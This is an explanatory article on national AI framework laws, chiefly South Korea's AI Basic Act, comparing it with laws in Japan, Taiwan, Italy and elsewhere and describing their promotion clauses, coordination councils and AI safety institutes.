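# National AI Framework Laws and the Role of AI Safety Institutes

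## What national AI framework laws and AI safety institutes are

A national AI framework law is a statute that sets out a country's overall approach to artificial intelligence, covering the state's goals, the public bodies responsible, and the basic duties of businesses that build or sell AI. South Korea has the most fully developed example. Its Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act provides for state support to the AI industry, a national council under the president, duties on businesses, and an AI safety institute, which is a public body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Japan, Taiwan, Italy, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed similar laws, though these differ widely in how far they bind anyone outside government.

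### What makes a law a framework statute

A framework statute sets goals, institutions and basic duties for a whole field and leaves much of the detail to later rules. Korean lawyers call this type of law *gibonbeop*, which translators render as "basic act" or "framework act". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "framework act" in its translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), but notes that "basic act" is more literal.

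In *기본법의 입법모델연구* (2006), a study for the Korea Legislation Research Institute, Young-Do Park counted 43 basic acts in Korea, the oldest from 1966. He found that they consist mostly of policy directions, plans and committees, and seldom settle what a citizen may or must do. According to Park, only Japan and Korea treat basic acts as a distinct class of law. *What Do Basic Acts Lead To?* (2020), a column from the health-policy think tank HGPI, explains that a Japanese basic act has the same formal force as any other act, but serves mainly to guide legislators and ministries.

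The AI Basic Act departs from this tradition by including a modest set of regulations. Articles 31 to 36 place duties on businesses, and Article 43 allows fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. Most disputes about the act concern these provisions.

A law's title is a poor guide to whether it is a framework law. Young-Do Park observed that many Korean "promotion acts" have much the same contents as basic acts, and that the choice of name is largely up to the drafter. Japan's AI law is titled a promotion act but is in substance a framework law. Conversely, the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the EU's law as a "legal framework", although it is a different kind of law from Korea's.

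Unlike a framework statute, a national strategy is a plan that a government can usually adopt or drop without a vote in parliament. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that a strategy can allocate money without giving anyone an enforceable right. Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, reports that the president's council finalised Korea's strategy, an action plan with 99 tasks, in February 2026. The action plan is also the three-year plan provided for in Article 6 of the Act, so Korea's framework statute provides for recurring strategies.

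An executive order comes from the head of government alone and mainly directs the government's own agencies. The US order of October 2023 on AI safety covered security, civil rights and procurement. Because it was not legislation, a new president could revoke it alone, and did so in January 2025. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the organisation's policy database, nonetheless lists the order among the "foundational AI legislation" that came before Korea's.

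A sectoral law deals with one industry or one kind of harm. Korea's election law, for example, bans election-related deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. Such a rule may be stricter than anything in the AI Basic Act, but it doesn't set policy for AI as a whole.

Framework statutes are hardest to distinguish from directly regulating codes, of which the EU AI Act is the leading case. That Act prohibits some uses of AI. It distinguishes the company that provides a high-risk system from the organisation that deploys it, and requires the provider to manage risks, govern its data, document the system, arrange human oversight and monitor performance after sale. For a company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026) records that the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose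 models in August 2026. The Korean Act bans no practices, puts most duties on a single category of "AI business operator" and leaves later rules to settle which operators have which duties. The difference is one of degree, since the EU Act also depends on technical standards for much of its detail. But the role a duty attaches to is usually clear from the text of the EU Act, which is often not true of the Korean Act.

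Sangchul Park, a law professor who has worked on proposals to amend the Korean Act, classifies countries differently. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), he asks whether a country applies one set of rules to every use of AI, which groups Korea and Vietnam with the EU, and Japan with the United States and Britain. His classification is better for estimating a company's regulatory burden. Classifying countries by whether they have a framework statute is more useful for seeing how a state organises its AI policy, and in that respect Japan and Korea look alike. Prabhakar and colleagues would add that neither classification should rest on one famous document, because a country's guidance, budgets and older laws may have more effect than its AI act.

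### Two borderline cases

South Korea's parliament has also approved an Act on the Promotion of Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Administration. MLex's *South Korea enacts law to foster public-sector AI development, use* gives its short name as the Public AI Act. Under the definition used here, it is a sectoral law rather than a second framework statute, because it covers AI in public administration and not AI in general.

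Scope determines whether a law counts as a national AI framework law, so a law that binds only the government can still qualify. Japan's law puts nearly all of its real obligations on the state, but it qualifies because its goals and institutions cover AI across the whole economy.

Italy's AI law is a borderline case of a national framework law. The EU AI Act applies in every member state without a national law, and IPU (2025), the world organisation of parliaments, notes that it reduces the need for further national AI laws. A law that only named the authorities and penalties for the EU rules would be an implementing act, because the EU would have set its goals and main duties. Italy's law does that job but also sets national principles and policy for AI, so it qualifies as a framework law. Its duties on companies are the weakest reason for including it, because the heavy ones come from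 the EU.

### The national laws at a glance

| Country | Adopted | Status in December 2026 | Does it bind private firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 26 December 2024 | In force since 22 January 2026; further amendments since 21 July 2026 | Yes, with modest fines, mostly on hold during a grace period |
| Japan | 28 May 2025 | In force since 4 June 2025 | Hardly: guidance and information requests, no fines |
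| Taiwan | December 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Not with penalties; it mainly directs government |
| Italy | 23 September 2025 | In force since 10 October 2025 | In part; most duties come from the EU AI Act |
| Vietnam | 10 December 2025 | In force since 1 March 2026 | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | November 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| Russia | 8 July 2026 | Mostly in force since 1 September 2026; developer duties start 1 March 2027 | Yes, for large foundation models |

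The last column matters most, and its entries fall along a scale. Japan's law centres on policies and principles and carries no monetary penalties, as White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* explains. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, describes Taiwan's approach similarly, as preferring voluntary guidelines. The first 2026 issue of Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* reported the Taiwanese legislature's vote.

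Vietnam's Law No. 134/2025/QH15 replaced AI provisions that parliament had passed six months earlier in a law on the digital technology industry. Hogan Lovells counts the new law among the first standalone AI statutes in Southeast Asia. Kazakhstan's law sets requirements for AI systems. It also gives people a right to know when AI makes decisions about them, according to *AI legislation*, Comparitech's ranking of 178 countries.

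Russia passed an AI law in 2026 that fits the definition only loosely. The State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) presents the law as a way to prioritize domestic AI. The law covers only part of AI. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) describes rules for large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run. The law defines "sovereign" models, which a Russian company must develop and control from start to finish, and "national" models, which may contain foreign open-source parts. The government may require public information systems to use only these two kinds. President Putin had signed the law by 26 July, when it was officially published, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин подписал закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026).

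Several of these countries and their supporters claim to have been first. Lee calls Korea's Act the first comprehensive national framework for AI, and Sangchul Park calls it the first law of its breadth to come fully into operation. Both claims depend on how broad a law must be to count, because Peru enacted a law to promote the use of AI in July 2023, and its regulations took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day as the Korean Act.

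### The layers of Korean law

A framework statute leaves so much to later rules that a business has to know what those rules are and how much weight each carries. KLRI's *Korean Legislation System* lists the ranks of Korean law from highest to lowest: the Constitution, acts of the National Assembly, presidential decrees, ordinances of the prime minister and the ministries, and administrative rules. A lower rule may not contradict a higher one. The Supreme Court makes the final ruling on whether it does, according to the Ministry of Government Legislation.

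The rules under the AI Basic Act have four layers. The Act itself creates the duties. The enforcement decree, a presidential decree dated 21 January 2026, sets thresholds, procedures and exemptions. Notices from the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the scheme, add technical details. Guidelines explain how the ministry interprets the Act, decree and notices, and are not binding. The ministry assigned four bodies, including the safety institute, to draft five guidelines.

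Article 36 of the Act requires foreign companies above a certain size that sell AI services in Korea to appoint a local representative, but the size thresholds appear only in the decree, so a company has to consult the decree to find out whether the duty applies to it. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, a company must appoint a representative if it meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

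The same holds for benefits. An amendment to the Act provides support for "AI-vulnerable groups", which the decree has to define. Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* reported that the ministry's draft included farm workers and women returning from a career break among them.

Low-ranking rules can still matter a lot in practice. Asia Business Daily's *The Importance of Administrative Rules for Substantive Rule of Law* gives the example of the warnings on a bottle of hand disinfectant, whose wording comes from the lowest tier of Korean law. Rank does affect how safely a company can rely on a rule. Changing the Act requires a vote of the National Assembly, and changing the decree requires the cabinet, but the ministry can rewrite a guideline by itself. A court that reads the Act differently from a guideline is also free to follow the Act.

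The Act gives "scant detail" on which companies each duty covers, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The ministry answered much of that question in guidelines. It treats an employer that screens applicants with a purchased AI tool as a mere "user", which owes none of the Act's duties on high-impact AI. This exemption rests on the guidelines, the layer of rules that is easiest to change. Sangchul Park argues that the ministry's reading changed the logic of the statute without amending it.

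### How the AI Basic Act came about

The government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019, and a first bill reached the National Assembly in July 2020. In February 2023 a subcommittee approved a version that combined several bills. Civic groups attacked its principle of "allow first, regulate later", and the National Human Rights Commission wanted the principle deleted. The bill got no further and lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024.

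In the next Assembly, the science and ICT committee merged 19 bills into one on 26 November 2024. The merged bill left out the disputed principle and softened the term "high-risk AI" to "high-impact AI". On 17 December the chairman of the judiciary committee urged members to pass the bill and fix any gaps later by amendment. According to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the full Assembly passed it on 26 December with broad support from both sides, during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. The act was promulgated on 21 January 2025, with a year to prepare before it took effect.

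Sangchul Park gives a political explanation for why the act combines industrial support with regulation. In his account, the ministry mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI and accepted regulatory duties to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. This is an insider's reading, based partly on informal remarks by officials and on his own involvement, but it fits a text that offers something to every side and postpones the difficult choices. The minister, Yoo Sang-im, gave another reason in the press release on the vote (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024), saying that the law would resolve uncertainty for companies and encourage large investments.

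The ministry fell behind schedule in the year set aside to prepare for the Act. It planned to release a draft decree by June 2025 but released it in September, and the final decree appeared the day before the Act took effect. In April 2025, a member of the Assembly proposed delaying enforcement by three years. Her bill failed, and the ministry instead decided not to impose fines for at least a year.

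By then the Assembly had already changed the Act. On 30 December 2025 it passed what MLex (2025) calls the first amendment, a merger of nine bills, although the official text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) also lists an amending act of 1 October 2025. Most of the December changes took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026. According to Digital Today, those that needed new provisions in the decree waited six months. These delayed changes cover priority for AI products in public purchasing, support for AI start-ups and help with costs for vulnerable groups. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reported the government's approval of the matching decree on 14 July, and the remaining amendments came into force on 21 July. More changes may follow, as BSA (2026), a trade group for software companies, wrote in July that work to adjust the Act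 was already under way.

### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without the power to impose penalties. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both governments created their institutes by executive decision, without a statute. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. South Korea opened its own in November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. Article 12 of the Act then gave the existing institute a legal basis. The ministry describes the institute's purpose as protecting people's lives, health and property from the dangers of AI.

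## How the laws promote AI development

A law promotes a technology when it commits the state to helping people develop, buy or use it. The strength of that commitment depends on the kind of clause. A duty, usually marked by "shall" or "must", requires a ministry to do something, even if only to adopt a policy. A permission, marked by "may", allows an agency to spend money or offer a service but does not require it to. A statement of aims helps officials and courts interpret the other clauses but does not require anyone to take a particular step.

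South Korea's AI Basic Act sets out its aims in Article 1, which in CSET's translation combines protecting "human rights and dignity" with "strengthening national competitiveness". Most of the duties and permissions to promote AI are in Article 6, on planning, and Articles 13 to 26, which form the chapter on industry. *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), an article-by-article summary from Vietnam's Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, distinguishes the duties from the permissions.

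| Subject | What the state must do | What the state may do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (Article 6) | Write a master plan every three years | |
| Research (13) | Publish the results of safety-related projects | Fund research, testing and commercialisation |
| Standards (14) | Cooperate with international standards bodies | Issue standards and encourage firms to follow them |
| Training data (15) | Run a single system for sharing data | Fund new datasets; charge fees |
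| Adoption (16) | | Advise, train and subsidise organisations that take up AI |
| Small firms and start-ups (17, 18) | Give small firms priority in support programmes | Fund and coach start-ups |
| Use across industries (19, 20) | Adopt policies to spread AI; try to improve existing rules | Favour AI projects in national research funding |
| Skills and exports (21, 22) | Train specialists; follow international trends | Recruit abroad; help firms enter foreign markets |
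| Clusters and test facilities (23, 24) | | Designate clusters; open test facilities to firms |
| Data centres (25) | Adopt policies for building and running them | Give money and administrative help |

Most of the government's duties under the Act involve planning, while funding is generally left to its discretion. A company therefore can't use the Act to claim a grant or time at a test facility. Small firms come closest to having a claim because they get priority, but that priority only helps where a programme already exists.

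### The Korean promotion chapter in practice

Article 6 is the firmest of the duties because it specifies which minister must prepare a plan, how often, and what it must cover. The science minister must consult other ministries and local governments, address topics such as skills, funding and trust, and get the approval of the president's council. The first plan, for 2026 to 2028, divides its 99 tasks into 326 recommendations, each with a deadline and a responsible ministry, which for 121 of them is the science ministry. Ministries had until the end of March 2026 to carry out 81 recommendations and have until the end of December for another 185, so about four-fifths of the recommendations are due in the plan's first year.

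The council set the direction of this plan in September 2025 and had a draft by November, before the Act took effect. The government evidently didn't need the Act to write a plan, but Article 6 requires later governments to write one too.

The Act requires the minister to run a single system through which companies can find and use training datasets. Korea already has about 200 data platforms, but according to the action plan they lack common standards and some of their data is out of date. Ministries also have no duty to connect their data to the existing central portal. The plan calls for a new national platform by the end of 2026 and for legislation that would make connection compulsory. Private companies are supposed to have free use of the Act's data system, although the minister may charge fees. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, an analysis by the US technology think tank ITIF,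 notes that the draft decree of September 2025 proposed fee exemptions for public, non-profit and educational users.

ITIF broadly approves of the promotion chapter but objects to three parts of it. For example, it wants industry rather than government to write technical standards. It also argues that Article 13 locks public research into fixed priorities by listing safety topics such as emergency-stop functions and privacy-protecting design. This objection looks overstated, since Article 13 only permits the government to fund those topics and has a separate clause for general AI research.

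ITIF's third objection, to the priority for small firms, is more serious. Large companies make most of the investment in AI and have the reach to export, so a rule that always favours small firms could misdirect funding. ITIF accepts that small firms create jobs and spread digital technology through the economy, but would prefer support that doesn't depend on a firm's size. In practice, the priority hasn't stopped the government from helping large projects. Shin & Kim's *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 지원을 위한 범부처 종합 지원 TF 본격 가동* (2026), a note by a Korean law firm, describes a task force that first met on 14 July 2026 to help very large private data centres obtain land, power, water and finance.

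National and local governments may, but need not, designate an area as an AI cluster and give the firms there money and technical help. They may also let companies use public facilities to test and certify products. When the Act took effect, the ministry presented access to these facilities as a way to lower barriers to testing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Launches Full-Scale Industry Support Centered on Governance, R&D, and Demonstration*.

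The Act also promotes AI by helping firms get temporary relief from other laws. If state-funded research leads to a product that combines AI with another industry, the government must actively support temporary permits and test exemptions under a separate law on information technology. Korea calls this a regulatory sandbox. In *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, patent attorney Eun-gu Kwon (2026) describes three exemptions from 2026. One allows a hospital system to record video of trauma patients, many of them unconscious, and ask for consent afterwards. Another lets delivery robots use unedited street video, and the third covers a phone service that detects the voices of scammers. Kwon points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers never applied to take part. The firms remain liable for any damage, and an exemption lifts only the rules it names.

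A short clause in a framework statute can lead to a much more specific law, as it did for data centres. Article 25 of the AI Basic Act requires little more than a supportive policy, but it supplies the definition of a data centre used in a special act on AI data centres, which the National Assembly passed on 7 May 2026. The special act merged six bills from both sides of the Assembly and should take effect in February 2027 (Shin & Kim, 2026, *인공지능 데이터센터 산업 진흥에 관한 특별법 국회 본회의 통과*). It is meant to overcome power shortages and slow permits, and it offers concrete benefits of a kind that the AI Basic Act rarely provides. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Prepare Subordinate Statutes for AI Data Center Special Act*, the science ministry will act as a single window for permits, with time limits, and smaller centres outside the capital region will not need an assessment of their effect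 on the power grid.

### What the amendments added in July 2026

The amending act of January 2026 added a stronger tool, public purchasing. Since 21 July, Article 16 has required public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy goods or commission services, though they don't have to choose one. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that, under the draft decree of May 2026, a product qualifies if an industry association with legal standing under Article 26 confirms that it uses AI. The ministry can add further products by notice. The association's confirmation doesn't cover quality or safety.

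A new Article 17-2 allows, but does not require, national and local governments to pay all or part of the cost of AI products for people who have difficulty using them. Most of the Act's spending clauses are similarly optional. The draft decree included disabled people, people aged 65 or over, welfare recipients and job seekers, but also people at universities outside the capital region and science and engineering personnel. The article is therefore partly a measure against exclusion and partly a general subsidy for using AI.

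A ministry can now ask the state's venture-capital agency to plan AI investments through its "fund of funds", a public fund that invests in other funds. Universities and companies can also now set up AI research institutes with the science minister's permission and then receive state help with research costs and infrastructure.

None of these changes clarifies the Act's regulatory duties. On the day the changes took effect, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that companies were still worried about unclear criteria, including those for high-impact AI.

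### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's 2025 law is almost entirely about promoting AI. Its four chapters cover general principles, basic measures, a national plan and a headquarters under the cabinet. It has no chapter on penalties. The principles include keeping the ability to develop AI within Japan and making the country's AI industry more competitive internationally, partly for national security.

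Most of the instructions in Japan's Act are to the government. In the official translation, the state "is to" support research from basic science to practical use, share computing facilities and datasets, train specialists and use AI in its own administration. It must also draw up an AI basic plan, which the headquarters drafts, the cabinet decides on and the prime minister publishes without delay. Unlike Korea's Article 6, the provision sets no interval for replacing the plan.

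Article 7 covers companies that develop or provide AI products and any company that wants to use AI in its work. These companies should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures, while universities and citizens need only "endeavor" to cooperate. The Act sets no fine for failing to cooperate, and what cooperation involves depends on which measures the government adopts.

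The Act has some means of responding to harm. Under Article 13, the government issues guidelines that follow international norms. Article 16 requires it to analyse cases in which the misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and then to give guidance or advice or take "other necessary measures". Article 25 also allows the headquarters to ask private parties for cooperation, which can include information, if it considers this particularly necessary. A company that refused would be failing in its duty to cooperate, but the likely harm would be to its reputation and its relations with the government.

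Prabhakar and colleagues, whose comparison of national policies runs to 15 August 2026, describe this as a system of guidance, information requests and public disclosure. By their account, Japan was still relying on persuasion more than a year after the Act took effect. Their study assesses what policies provide on paper, so it can't show whether companies have changed their behaviour. Japan's public computing capacity isn't evidence of what the Act has achieved either, because the ABCI 3.0 supercomputer, with 6,128 advanced Nvidia chips, opened to users in January 2025, four months before parliament passed the Act.

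### Can one ministry promote and police AI?

Korea's approach creates a conflict of interest for its science ministry that Japan's approach largely avoids. The Korean ministry writes the master plan, supports research and start-ups, and leads the data-centre task force. It also decides, on request, whether an AI system is high-impact, receives safety reports on the largest models, and investigates possible violations. Because the ministry's success depends on the industry's growth, it has a reason to be lenient when strict enforcement could slow investment.

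In a November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the ministry said that it had "focused on promoting rather than regulating". It also announced the grace period for fines and promised to help companies with the costs of certification and impact assessments. This approach could reflect a conflict of interest, but the ministry may simply be following the Act. Seung-yeop Yang (2025) concludes in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* that the Act combines European protection of rights with American promotion of industry, and leans towards promotion. A separate regulator applying the same text might also have been lenient at first.

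Defenders of the Korean arrangement usually argue that a single law makes the trade-off visible. Legislators had to put competitiveness and human rights in the same article, and anyone can compare the Act's benefits for companies with their obligations under it. ITIF argues that strategy, promotion and regulation affect one another wherever a country puts them. In its view, a single statute increases both the possible gains and the harm from mistakes, because weak regulation can undermine the rest of the law.

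This defence is a better argument for having one law than for having one ministry, because the National Assembly could have kept a single statute and given enforcement to a different body. Decisions are also less visible below the level of the statute, where the ministry made some of the most important ones, including the grace period and the narrow reading of who counts as a deployer. ITIF would leave regulation to the ministries for health, finance and transport, mainly because they know their fields better. The draft decree partly did this by treating compliance with certain other laws, such as the one on digital medical products, as compliance with the AI Basic Act. The conflict is therefore greatest for general-purpose AI, which has no sector ministry of its own.

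### Money and results so far

Korea has sharply increased its spending on AI, but it is hard to credit the Act with the increase. Article 37 requires the state to plan for stable funding but sets no amount, and the increase was already under way before the Act took effect. ITIF put the government's AI budget at 10.1 trillion won for 2026 (about $6.7 billion), up from 3.3 trillion won in 2025. In April 2025, *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025), a joint paper by several ministries, set out a proposed extra AI budget of about 1.8 trillion won, including 1.46 trillion for 10,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI models.

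The action plan of February 2026 moved the government's deadline for having at least 50,000 processors from 2030 to the end of 2028. The plan also called for a survey of the country's existing processors by mid-2026, which suggests that the government didn't yet have a full count.

The clearest results so far are legal and administrative: the master plan, the purchasing rule, the data-centre act and the task force. Some of the most useful help for developers has come through other laws. On 20 August 2026, for example, the Assembly amended the data protection law to let developers use lawfully collected personal data to build AI if anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough. Kwon explains that they must show a public need, take extra precautions and get approval from the data protection commission. The change takes effect six months after promulgation. It will allow developers generally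 to use data in a way that some could previously test only under a sandbox exemption.

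## National bodies that coordinate AI policy

Many ministries share responsibility for AI. In Korea, the science ministry administers the AI Basic Act, but the data protection commission approves some uses of personal data, and the health and defence ministries have their own AI projects. Most AI framework laws therefore name a body to keep the government's policies consistent.

Coordination means bringing the plans, rules and projects of several ministries into line while each ministry keeps its own powers. It goes further than advice, because an adviser can criticise a plan but can't settle a dispute between two ministries. A regulator instead applies rules to companies and other outsiders, usually with the power to penalise them. Korea's science ministry, for example, regulates AI companies but has no authority over the health ministry. The president's AI council can influence both ministries,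 though it can't impose fines.

What a coordination body can achieve depends largely on its chair's rank, its authority over ministries, its control of budgets and its staff. A chair who outranks the ministers can settle their disputes. If the body's decisions bind ministries, it can hold them to a plan; otherwise it has to persuade them. A body that controls budgets can fund its recommendations, which ministries can rarely act on without money. A body with its own staff can check what ministries tell it, while one that borrows staff may come to share the lending ministry's view.

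| Body | Chair | Binds ministries? | Controls budgets? | Own staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: Presidential Council on National AI Strategy | President | Partly: the master plan needs its approval | No | Support team and a full-time vice chair |
| Japan: AI Strategic Headquarters | Prime minister | Through the cabinet, which decides on the plan | No | No: the Cabinet Office does the work |
| Taiwan: National AI Strategy Special Committee | Premier | Through the premier's authority | No | No: the science council assists |
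| Italy: two national AI authorities | No shared chair | No: they mainly supervise the market | No | Yes, in each agency |

### Korea's presidential council

The AI Basic Act originally provided for a National Artificial Intelligence Committee, which Shin & Kim describe as mainly advisory. President Lee Jae-myung had promised during his campaign to lead AI policy himself. A presidential decree of 4 September 2025 replaced the committee with the present council, which also sets long-term strategy, coordinates policy between ministries, and checks that ministries carry it out. The first amendment to the Act then wrote the council into the statute, so a later president would need the National Assembly's agreement to abolish it.

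Article 7 sets out the council's membership, with the president as chair. The 2025 reform raised the number of members from 45 to 50 and the number of vice chairs from one to three, and made the civilian vice chair a full-time post. It also added the ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business. Some members come from outside government, so Article 9 sets rules for excluding members from decisions in which they have a personal interest.

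Under Article 8, the council decides on the master plan, research and investment strategy, infrastructure such as data centres, and changes to regulation. It can influence ministries' spending plans, but the money stays in their budgets. It can also make recommendations to state bodies. A body advised to improve its laws or practices must draw up a plan for doing so, but the Act sets no penalty for a weak plan.

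Much of the detailed work happens below the full council. Article 10 provides for expert committees, and according to the action plan, eight subcommittees, six task forces and other groups held about 100 meetings in the three months before the first draft. The ministries' "AI officers", usually vice ministers, meet in a separate council under the president's AI secretary. That council held its fifth meeting on 2 October 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*.

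The enforcement decree gives the council a support team, but the council's leadership has been unstable. In spring 2026 a vice chair left to run for the National Assembly and the science minister filled the vacancy, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026). This meant that the head of a ministry the council coordinates was helping to run it. A new full-time vice chair, Ha Jung-woo, took office at the end of August. In Financial News' *Rapid policy decisions, active coordination on key issues* (2026), he promised quick decisions and active coordination between ministries.

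Article 11 of the Act also provides for an AI Policy Center, which does research, helps develop policy and supports international cooperation. The center has no authority over ministries. It answers to the science minister, who establishes, designates or operates it, so it doesn't give the council an independent source of analysis.

The council's response to a fire shows how much it relies on the president's authority, rather than its own limited legal powers, to take on large problems. In September 2025 a battery fire at a state data centre in Daejeon shut down 709 government systems, and full recovery took 95 days. On 28 September the president told the council to redesign how the state manages its information systems. The council's plan, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), followed in February.

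### The November 2026 guidance on AI laws

On 6 November 2026 the council adopted guidance for ministries on when and how to write AI laws, in response to a sharp rise in AI bills. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the current Assembly received 477 bills that mention AI from its opening in 2024 to 19 October 2026, about 29 months. The previous Assembly received 170 in its four-year term. The monthly rate rose about 4.7 times, from between three and four bills to more than 16.

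These figures overstate how much AI regulation is coming, because they count bills rather than laws and include any bill that mentions AI. Conflicting rules are still a risk. If two ministries defined the same kind of AI system differently, for example, a company that sells medical software might have to satisfy both definitions. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026) describes the guidance as intended to prevent such overlaps and clashes.

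The guidance sorts AI laws into four fields: developing AI, spreading its use in industry and government, ensuring safety and trust, and preventing misuse. It then sets four directions for new legislation:

- **Build on the AI Basic Act.** If the Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, the ministry should amend that law or its lower-level rules before proposing a new statute.
- **Fill the gap in defence and national security.** The AI Basic Act doesn't cover these fields, so the government will consider a separate law for them first.
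- **Make the rules more predictable for business.** Ministries should clarify existing standards rather than add duties.
- **Respond quickly to harm.** If misuse of AI poses a real danger to life, health or basic rights that existing law can't easily address, the government should legislate quickly.

The preference for amendment is practical because an amended law can keep using definitions that companies and courts already know. But a general AI law can become hard to follow if every ministry adds its own exceptions, and some problems need detailed rules that would look out of place in it. New rules in the AI Basic Act would also tend to give the science ministry more work and influence. The guidance reduces this last problem by letting ministries amend their own laws instead.

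Despite this preference, the guidance allows a separate law where speed matters for competitiveness, and gives AI data centres as an example. The Assembly had passed a special act on data centres six months earlier, so this exception partly reflects a choice lawmakers had already made.

### What happens if someone ignores the guidance

The council plans to help ministries use the guidance when they review draft laws, and then check whether they follow it. 김 mentions no penalty for ministries that don't. But the government's own bills must pass through the cabinet, which the president also chairs, so the president could stop a bill that conflicts with the guidance. Ministries therefore have a good reason to comply, as long as the council's staff notice the conflict and the president thinks it is worth acting on.

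The council has much less influence over the Assembly. Members of the Assembly introduce most Korean bills, and the guidance is addressed to ministries. A ministry can cite it when a parliamentary committee asks for the government's opinion on a member's bill, but the committee doesn't have to agree. Article 5 of the AI Basic Act calls for later AI laws to fit the Act's purpose, but it has limited force because one Assembly can't use an ordinary statute to stop a later Assembly from passing a different law. The president can send a bill back, but the Assembly can override him with a two-thirds vote.

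The council therefore has to win lawmakers over. 조 (2026) reports in *하정우 부위원장 “AI 대전환 성패는 지역이 좌우”* that Ha spoke at the launch of an AI group in the Assembly on 26 October, eleven days before the council adopted the guidance. The guidance may well reduce the number of competing bills from ministries, but it is less likely to reduce the overall number of bills unless the parties in the Assembly adopt the same approach.

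### Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters

The prime minister chairs the headquarters that Japan's AI Promotion Act created. The chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all other ministers are members. Korea's council, by contrast, includes outside experts as well as ministers.

This arrangement makes the headquarters powerful even though the Act gives it few powers to compel others. The headquarters drafts the national AI plan, and ministers who helped write the draft would find it hard to reject the plan in cabinet or ignore it later. It also promotes the plan's implementation, proposes other important measures and carries out "overall coordination". Under Article 25, it can ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents, opinions and explanations.

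The prime minister can give direct instructions at its meetings. Prime Minister Takaichi gave seven on 19 December 2025, according to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026). The first was to make full use of Gennai, the government's own AI system, and to open it to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026.

The headquarters scores lower on money and staff. The Act requires the state to take necessary financial measures but gives the headquarters no budget to distribute, and the Cabinet Office handles its administrative work. Relying on the Cabinet Office is less of a weakness than relying on an ordinary ministry, because the Cabinet Office already serves the prime minister and works across government.

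### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

Taiwan's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 14 January 2026, sets principles for the government's work on AI, including human autonomy, privacy, security and transparency. Other laws apply to matters the Act does not cover. Article 2 makes the National Science and Technology Council, the government's science agency, the central authority for the Act. Other agencies remain responsible for matters within their remit.

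The Act also requires the cabinet to set up a National AI Strategy Special Committee. The premier convenes it, and its members include experts, agency heads, industry representatives and local government leaders. The committee must meet at least once a year, with extra meetings for urgent events, according to DIGITIMES. The cabinet announced the committee on 21 May 2026, four months after the Act took effect. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the science council is to draft national AI development guidelines, which the committee will review.

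Taiwan's committee has a senior chair, but the rest of its design is weak. It meets once a year, which is enough to approve a plan but hardly enough to deal with disputes as they arise. It also depends on the science council for drafts and staff work, so it may struggle to challenge that agency. Responsibilities below the committee are also divided, since the digital ministry is responsible for promoting a framework for assessing AI risks. DIGITIMES warns that this structure could make it harder to tell which agency is responsible for what.

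### Italy's two authorities

Italy needed authorities to apply the EU AI Act, so Article 20 of its Law 132 of 2025 names two existing agencies. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) promotes AI and oversees the bodies that check whether AI systems meet EU requirements. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises the market, can inspect and penalise, and is Italy's contact point for the EU. Financial regulators continue to supervise AI in finance.

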